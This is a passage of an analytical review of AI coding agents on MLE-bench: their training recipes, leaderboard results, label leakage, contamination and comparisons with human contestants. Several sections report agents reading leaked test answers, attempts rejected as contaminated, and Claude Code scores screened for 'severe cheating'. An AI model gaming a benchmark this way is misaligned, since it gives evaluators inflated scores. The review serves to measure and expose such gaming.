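MLExpert learns to work as a coding agent over long runs. It first imitates general coding and tool use, then machine learning runs by two other models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max. The tasks for these runs came from 154 Kaggle competitions that the team converted automatically, 134 from MLE-Dojo, and scientific problems from 164 papers in Nature-family journals. The team removed tasks that overlap with MLE-bench or NatureBench. It kept 636 runs after dropping Kaggle runs whose best submission ranked in the bottom 40% of the leaderboard. It also cut off the ends of runs that got clearly worse after their best submission.

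The last stage is reinforcement learning. It divides a run into windows, each covering everything the model does between one experiment's result and the next, and all the decisions in a window share one reward:

| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Error caused by the model | −1.0 |
| No error, but nothing to score | −0.6 |
| Valid submission without a medal | −0.4 |
| Bronze or silver | 1.0 |
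| Gold | 2.0 |

A valid submission gets another 0.2 if it beats the previous one and loses 0.2 if it is worse. Training can use a window as soon as its experiment finishes, without waiting for the run to end. The training software spent 39% of its time waiting for results, compared with 88% for GRPO on whole runs.

The medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 37.9% to 47.0% after general imitation, 62.1% after imitating machine learning runs, and 72.7% after reinforcement learning. Imitation accounts for about 24 of the 35 points gained. Reinforcement learning added the other 10.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 19 based on three test runs per version. After GRPO on whole runs, the rate was 56.1%, compared with 62.1% before it, though this difference could be due to chance.

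The next table compares MLExpert with other models, first in its own harness and then in a general-purpose one (Codex for MiniMax and GPT models, Claude Code for the rest). The first four models are the same size.

| Model | MLExpert's harness | General-purpose harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (base model) | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% |
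| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Preview | 63.6% | – |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% |

MLExpert performs far better than the other models of its size and as well as several much larger ones. The larger models had only one run in each harness, so a difference of one or two competitions means little.

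*Frontis-MA1* trains the model for a search harness, on the four operators draft, debug, improve and crossover. Because tasks use different metrics, its reinforcement learning rescales each task's scores to the range the model has recently reached. A reward spread over the full range of AUC would hardly distinguish bronze from gold on the toxic-comments leaderboard, where the two differ by 0.001. The training also gives extra weight to the best program in each group, because a search needs only one excellent solution.

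In the same harness, with 12 hours per task on one consumer graphics card, training raised the medal rate from 39.4% to 60.6%. An improved search, which included lessons from other competitions, raised it to 71.2%. The same training raised the older Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate from 34.9% to 53.0%.

### Fewer crashes or better methods?

Part of the improvement comes from fewer failures. Over 66 attempts, Cai and colleagues' model produced 10 more valid submissions after training and won 16 more medals. For Frontis-MA1, the gains were 6 valid submissions and 14 medals. Even if every additional valid submission had won a medal, the other additional medals would have to come from better solutions.

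Those better solutions could be due to fewer crashes, which leave more time for working programs. The first valid submission of each run helps separate the two effects. Before AceGRPO training, the model needed an average of 18.5 steps to produce one, and 10.7% of these first submissions were good enough for a medal. After training, it needed 3.7 steps, and 27.3% were good enough. The model therefore wrote better programs from the start.

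The trained model also kept improving throughout the 12 hours, while the untrained one stopped after about six. *MLExpert* gives an example from a competition on identifying birds by sound. The imitation-only version improved from an AUC of 0.60 to 0.88. The fully trained version started at 0.58 and reached 0.964 by replacing hand-made audio features with pretrained audio networks and then adjusting how it trained them. This is a single example chosen by the researchers. None of the experiments shows whether training taught the models new methods or made them choose better among methods they already knew.

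### Changing the harness

A model might also learn habits that help only in the harness used for training. MLExpert gained 35 points in its own harness and 27 in Claude Code, so most of the gain carried over.

The *Synthetic Sandbox* models had more mixed results. Their training used ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and running code. The table shows how many medals they won in the 22 Lite competitions before and after training.

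| Harness | 14 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4 → 5 | 3 → 6 |
| AIDE | 6 → 7 | 3 → 3 |
| AIRA | 2 → 5 | 4 → 6 |

The larger model gained nothing in AIDE, though with such small numbers this could be chance.

Supervised fine-tuning on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the 60 original tasks transferred badly. In MLE-Dojo's own harness, the 30-billion-parameter model produced valid submissions on 71.0% of tasks before training, 17.7% after this fine-tuning and 83.9% after reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks. MLExpert, however, owes most of its improvement to supervised fine-tuning. It learned from many more runs and began with general tool use, which may have made it less dependent on one format.

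### Tests on other benchmarks

The MLE-Dojo test used 62 tasks outside MLE-bench Lite. In MLE-Dojo's own harness, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's HumanRank score from 29.1 to 38.6. In AIDE, the score rose only from 26.0 to 28.7, and the 14-billion-parameter model's score hardly changed.

On ten NatureBench tasks in Claude Code, MLExpert matched the published result on seven and clearly surpassed it on five, while its base model matched it on four and clearly surpassed it on none. Frontis-MA1 matched the published result on seven tasks, compared with five for the same base model in the same search harness. Ten tasks are too few for precise conclusions, and MLExpert had trained on other problems built from papers in the same family of journals.

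*MLExpert* also reports two tests less like Kaggle competitions. In one, the model had to write a program that uses a small fixed model, GPT-4.1 nano, to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model developed its program on the 2025 problems, and the researchers tested the program on the problems from 2023, 2024 and 2026. MLExpert's program solved 43.7% of the test problems, compared with 38.1% for the imitation-only version's program and 23.3% for the base model's. Each figure comes from a single program, so another search might have given a different result.

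The other test used 12 research tasks in which the model tries to improve one part of an existing system, such as a clustering method. On a scale from 0 to 1, MLExpert averaged 0.425 and its base model 0.322. MLExpert scored higher on ten tasks, but four of them account for almost nine-tenths of the total gain.

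## How well do agents do now, and how far can the scores be trusted?

The best published medal rate on the full MLE-bench rose from 17% in October 2024 to 80% in August 2026. Agents have clearly become much better at this work, but the newest scores need careful reading because some tasks contain their own answers and the models may have been trained on the winning solutions.

### The leaderboard since 2024

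MLE-bench's maintainers keep a public leaderboard of results on all 75 tasks. The table lists its top entries over time, up to April 2026. An asterisk marks entries whose developers reported using leaked test labels.

| Date | Agent | Backbone | Hours per task | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 36.4% |
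| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 48.4% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | LoongFlow* | Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 62.7% |
| February 2026 | Disarray* | Four models | 24 | 77.8% |

Better models and better harnesses both seem to have contributed to higher scores. R&D-Agent's medal rate rose from 22.4% with o1-preview to 35.1% with GPT-5, although its developers may also have changed the harness in the four months between the two entries. ML-Master scored 29.3% with DeepSeek-R1 in June 2025, and InternAgent scored 36.4% with the same model three months later.

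### Results from later in 2026

By October 2026 the leaderboard had stopped accepting new entries, as Jin and colleagues report, so the latest scores come from developers' own papers.

*ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports a medal rate of 70.2% over three runs with a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The harness saves copies of the agent's whole working folder, so the agent can return to an earlier state and try a different direction. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison is 65.3%, by MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

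ScienceFlow leads because of its results on the medium-complexity tasks, where it won medals in 74.6% of attempts and no other system in the comparison exceeded about 64%. On the low-complexity tasks, six of the ten results are the same, 80.3%, or 53 medals in 66 attempts. MLE-bench Lite therefore no longer distinguishes between the best agents, perhaps partly because of its crowded leaderboards.

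In a matched comparison by Brilliantov and colleagues, the ScienceFlow harness won medals in only 34.4% of attempts with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its developers' results would predict about 71% for the same mix of low, medium and high-complexity tasks.

Two known differences explain less than half of this gap. Brilliantov and colleagues used one graphics processor where the developers allowed two, which lowers the score by about seven points, by the developers' estimate. They had also repaired three tasks with leaked answers, which could have lowered it by up to ten more. Running the model at maximum reasoning effort may also have contributed, since MLEvolve won no medals with this model at that setting in a smaller test. A published score may therefore be hard for another team to reproduce.

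The 80% comes from *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own harness, also called Praxist, with Claude Code. Praxist runs experiments in generations, and after each one a panel of agents reviews the findings and plans the next. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Praxist won medals on 60 of the 75 tasks (80.0%), including 49 golds. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 won 55 medals (73.3%), including 34 golds. Model fees were about $3,054 for Praxist and $38,370 for Claude Code.

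Neither result is comparable with the leaderboard. Each comes from a single pass over the tasks, with up to eight experiments per task running at once, each on an H100 processor. For Praxist, Li and colleagues report the highest-scoring official attempt that passed their integrity check. They appear to have chosen the attempt by its official score (oracle selection), which standard medal rates don't do.

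Praxist's lead also looks smaller in the raw scores. On the 70 tasks where both systems have a score, Claude Code did better on 36 and Praxist on 33, with one tie. Claude Code has no accepted score on the other five after a screen for severe cheating, so those tasks count as failures. If it had won medals on all five, it would have had 60 medals, the same as Praxist.

Results for other recent models mostly cover subsets of the benchmark. In *MLExpert*'s harness, Kimi K3 beat the human median on 21 of the 22 Lite competitions and won gold on 14, while GPT-5.6 Sol beat the median on 20 and won gold on 13. These are single runs on the easiest part of the benchmark. On the repaired set of 30 mostly harder tasks, Malena with GLM 5.2 had the best medal rate in Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, at 62.5%.

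### Tasks that contain their own answers

Label leakage means that the test answers can be read from the files given to the agent. MLE-bench's maintainers list four tasks with it. In one, the agent has to predict which online requests for a free pizza will succeed, and a column in the data reveals the outcome. An agent can benefit from such a column without trying to cheat, because a model trained on all the columns can learn the pattern. In other cases, the agent would have to open a file it doesn't need and recognise the answers in it.

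The four tasks can raise a medal rate on the full benchmark by as much as 5.3 percentage points. The effect can be larger on smaller sets. Three of the four are in OpenAI's 30-task subset, where they can add ten points, and the pizza task alone can add 4.5 points on Lite.

The leaderboard has a column for known leakage, which the maintainers have ticked since April 2025 when developers report that their agent used leaked labels. An agent with an empty cell may still have used leaked labels, because the column relies on these reports.

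The listed leaks can't explain most of Disarray's lead over the best unmarked entries. Even if Disarray won medals on all four leaky tasks and MLEvolve won none, Disarray's medal rate on the other 71 tasks would be 76.5%, compared with 64.8% for MLEvolve. Disarray's combination of four frontier models may account for some of the difference. Disarray may also have found unlisted leaks.

The maintainers postponed repairs to keep old entries comparable. They planned to publish all the fixes together as a second version of the benchmark and add a leaderboard column to separate the two sets of results.

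Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the leaky tasks they used, while *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* used ten tasks exactly as MLE-bench prepares them, including the pizza competition. Two studies can therefore report different medal rates even when they list the same tasks.

Comparisons within one study are safer, since every agent gets the same files. But leaks may still favour some designs, because a coding agent that looks through its folders is more likely to find an answer file than a harness that gives the backbone model only a summary of the data.

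Checking for misuse can take a lot of work. Li and colleagues rejected 90,423 of Praxist's attempts because they came from lines of work that the team judged contaminated. One bad attempt can disqualify everything built on it, so this count overstates the number of separate cases of cheating. On nine tasks, the team had to replace the best result with one from a clean line, and the medal got worse on four of them.

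Web searches and stored advice can also give an agent the answers. Some developers exclude the tested competitions by name from their agent's knowledge, but Jin and colleagues point out that later editions of those competitions remain. For example, Kaggle's second AI Mathematical Olympiad competition builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal programs reuses code from the first winner.

Other developers collect advice from competition websites without reporting whether they left out the competitions used in the test. Jin and colleagues give MLEvolve, which shares the top unmarked score on the leaderboard, as an example. They say that concerns about such practices were one reason the leaderboard stopped accepting entries.

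### Memorised competitions

A backbone's training data may include material from the competitions it is tested on, because the descriptions, discussions and many of the winning programs are public. This exposure is called contamination, and removing leaked files does not prevent it.

Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for contamination in two ways. They first measured how familiar its base model was with each competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts, which often describe winning solutions. They measured familiarity as the average probability the model gave each successive token, because models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have seen in training. GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition did not predict its score there.

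They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, for instance by removing their names and all references to Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

These tests make a large effect unlikely for GPT-4o but can't rule out a moderate one. The two medal rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the disguise could have lowered GPT-4o's rate by as much as 2.4 points, over a quarter of its medals. A model might recognise a competition from its data, which the researchers didn't disguise. The most discussed competitions may also have been the hardest to win, which could hide a benefit from familiarity.

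The results are still weaker evidence about newer models. GPT-4o often failed to produce a valid submission, so it may have been unable to use the solutions it remembered. A model that can build a complicated winning solution has more to gain from remembering one. Newer models may also have seen more of the material, including papers about MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues say their findings are not guaranteed to hold for future models.

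In 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues checked Malena's programs for copied code by comparing them with 1,350 published human solutions to the same 30 competitions. For each pair of files, they measured how much of the smaller one also appeared in the larger one. This detects copied fragments better than MLE-bench's own plagiarism score, which stays low when a short program copies part of a long one.

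Malena's programs shared very little code with the human ones. In 99% of the pairs, the shared code made up at most 2.0% of the smaller file. For pairs of human solutions, the corresponding figure was 45.3%, presumably because Kaggle contestants often reuse each other's code. None of the 924,750 pairs exceeded the researchers' limits for suspicious similarity.

A second test used a language model to compare what the programs do rather than their exact wording. For a typical pair from the same competition, Malena's program was about as similar to a human solution as two human solutions were to each other. The most similar pairs of a Malena program and a human solution, where copying would show up, were less alike than the most similar pairs of human solutions.

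Both tests look for copied code, so they could miss a remembered strategy. In a competition on eye disease, Malena used its own predictions on unlabelled images as extra training data with two different backbones. Brilliantov and colleagues describe this as rediscovering a technique known from Kaggle, but the models may have read about it. Human contestants also learn from old competitions, but they could not read the winning solution to the competition they were in.

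Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that a model with memorised solutions should do nearly as well without a coding agent's tools as with them. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did much better with the tools, which is evidence against their recalling solutions word for word. It isn't evidence against their remembering which method won, because an agent that knows the method still has to write and debug the program.

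Results from other benchmarks are another reason to be cautious about agents' scores. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on new questions modelled on a popular set of mathematics problems. The survey recommends building tests from material that appeared after a model's training data ends.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination of several other benchmarks has recently become much worse. Its strictest test requires a model to reproduce a question, its accompanying material and the correct answer. Even this test can raise false alarms. Four models reproduced 12.6–14.4% of the WinoGrande benchmark, but its questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one from the other without having seen it.

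Contamination matters less for comparing harnesses than for judging what a model can do. *AgentGA* (2026), which presents another agent for Kaggle tasks, points out that two agents with the same backbone start with the same prior knowledge. Comparing an agent with humans doesn't control for that knowledge. An agent that beats 70% of humans may be relying on what its backbone remembers, and may do much worse on an unfamiliar problem.

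### The comparison with human contestants

Chan and colleagues note that only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions by October 2024. Kaggle's Grandmaster title requires five gold medals, and o1-preview averaged seven gold medals each time it was run on MLE-bench. These comparisons overstate the agents' ability, because the agents are competing against old results and have newer tools than the people who achieved them.

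The table shows how much the difficulty of winning a gold medal varies. The programs come from *Diversity over Scale* (2026), in which open-weight models each wrote a first program without refining it. The gold thresholds come from *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*. All scores are AUCs.

| Competition | Human teams | First program | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults in online comments | 50 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
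| Birds in sound recordings | 81 | 0.676 | 0.935 |
| Whale calls | 129 | 0.548 | 0.990 |
| Pizza requests | 462 | 0.569 | 0.979 |
| Artificial table data (May 2022) | 1,152 | 0.883 | 0.998 |

On the insults task, a 12-billion-parameter model's first attempt was good enough for gold. Kaggle ran that competition in 2012, when contestants had no large pretrained language models to build on. MLE-bench didn't need to create a new test set for this task, so an easier test set doesn't explain the result. On the other four tasks, the first programs fell far short of gold. Some contestants may also have found the leak in the pizza data, which would explain the very high threshold on that task.

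Some of the differences favour the human contestants, who often had weeks or months, as well as public leaderboard scores and slightly more training data. Overall, the differences still seem to favour the agents, judging by their lower medal rates on Kaggle's real leaderboards in the *KompeteAI* tests.

Competitions that are still open avoid some of these problems, since the human contestants have access to the same tools and no winning solution exists yet. The ten-round agent's average percentile of 81.3 on K-LIVE comes from competitions like these. However, it was measured on the public leaderboards while other contestants could still improve their entries. Final positions on the private leaderboards would be a better test.

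### Medal rates and the automation of AI research

Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a measure for safety policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They argued that a model that can solve a large fraction of the benchmark could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. Agents now win medals on most of the benchmark, so evidence from real research work can help test that argument.

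A high medal rate doesn't by itself show that a model has reached the framework's thresholds. OpenAI concluded in the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex that the model did not reach "High" capability on AI self-improvement. In February 2026, Disarray reached its 77.8% with four models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, though the other three and the leaked labels also contributed to that score.

One reason for the difference is that MLE-bench leaves out much of what researchers do. Chan and colleagues chose competitions with a clearly stated problem, clean and well-documented data, and a metric to optimise, whereas AI researchers often have to work these out themselves. The benchmark does cover some research skills, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly.

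In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. If researchers mostly hand over tasks they expect an agent to manage, these rates overstate what agents could do across all the company's research.

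Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar mismatch between benchmarks and real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

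On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Kaggle competitions do little to test for these weaknesses, because the agent doesn't have to decide which results matter, and a fixed metric scores its work.
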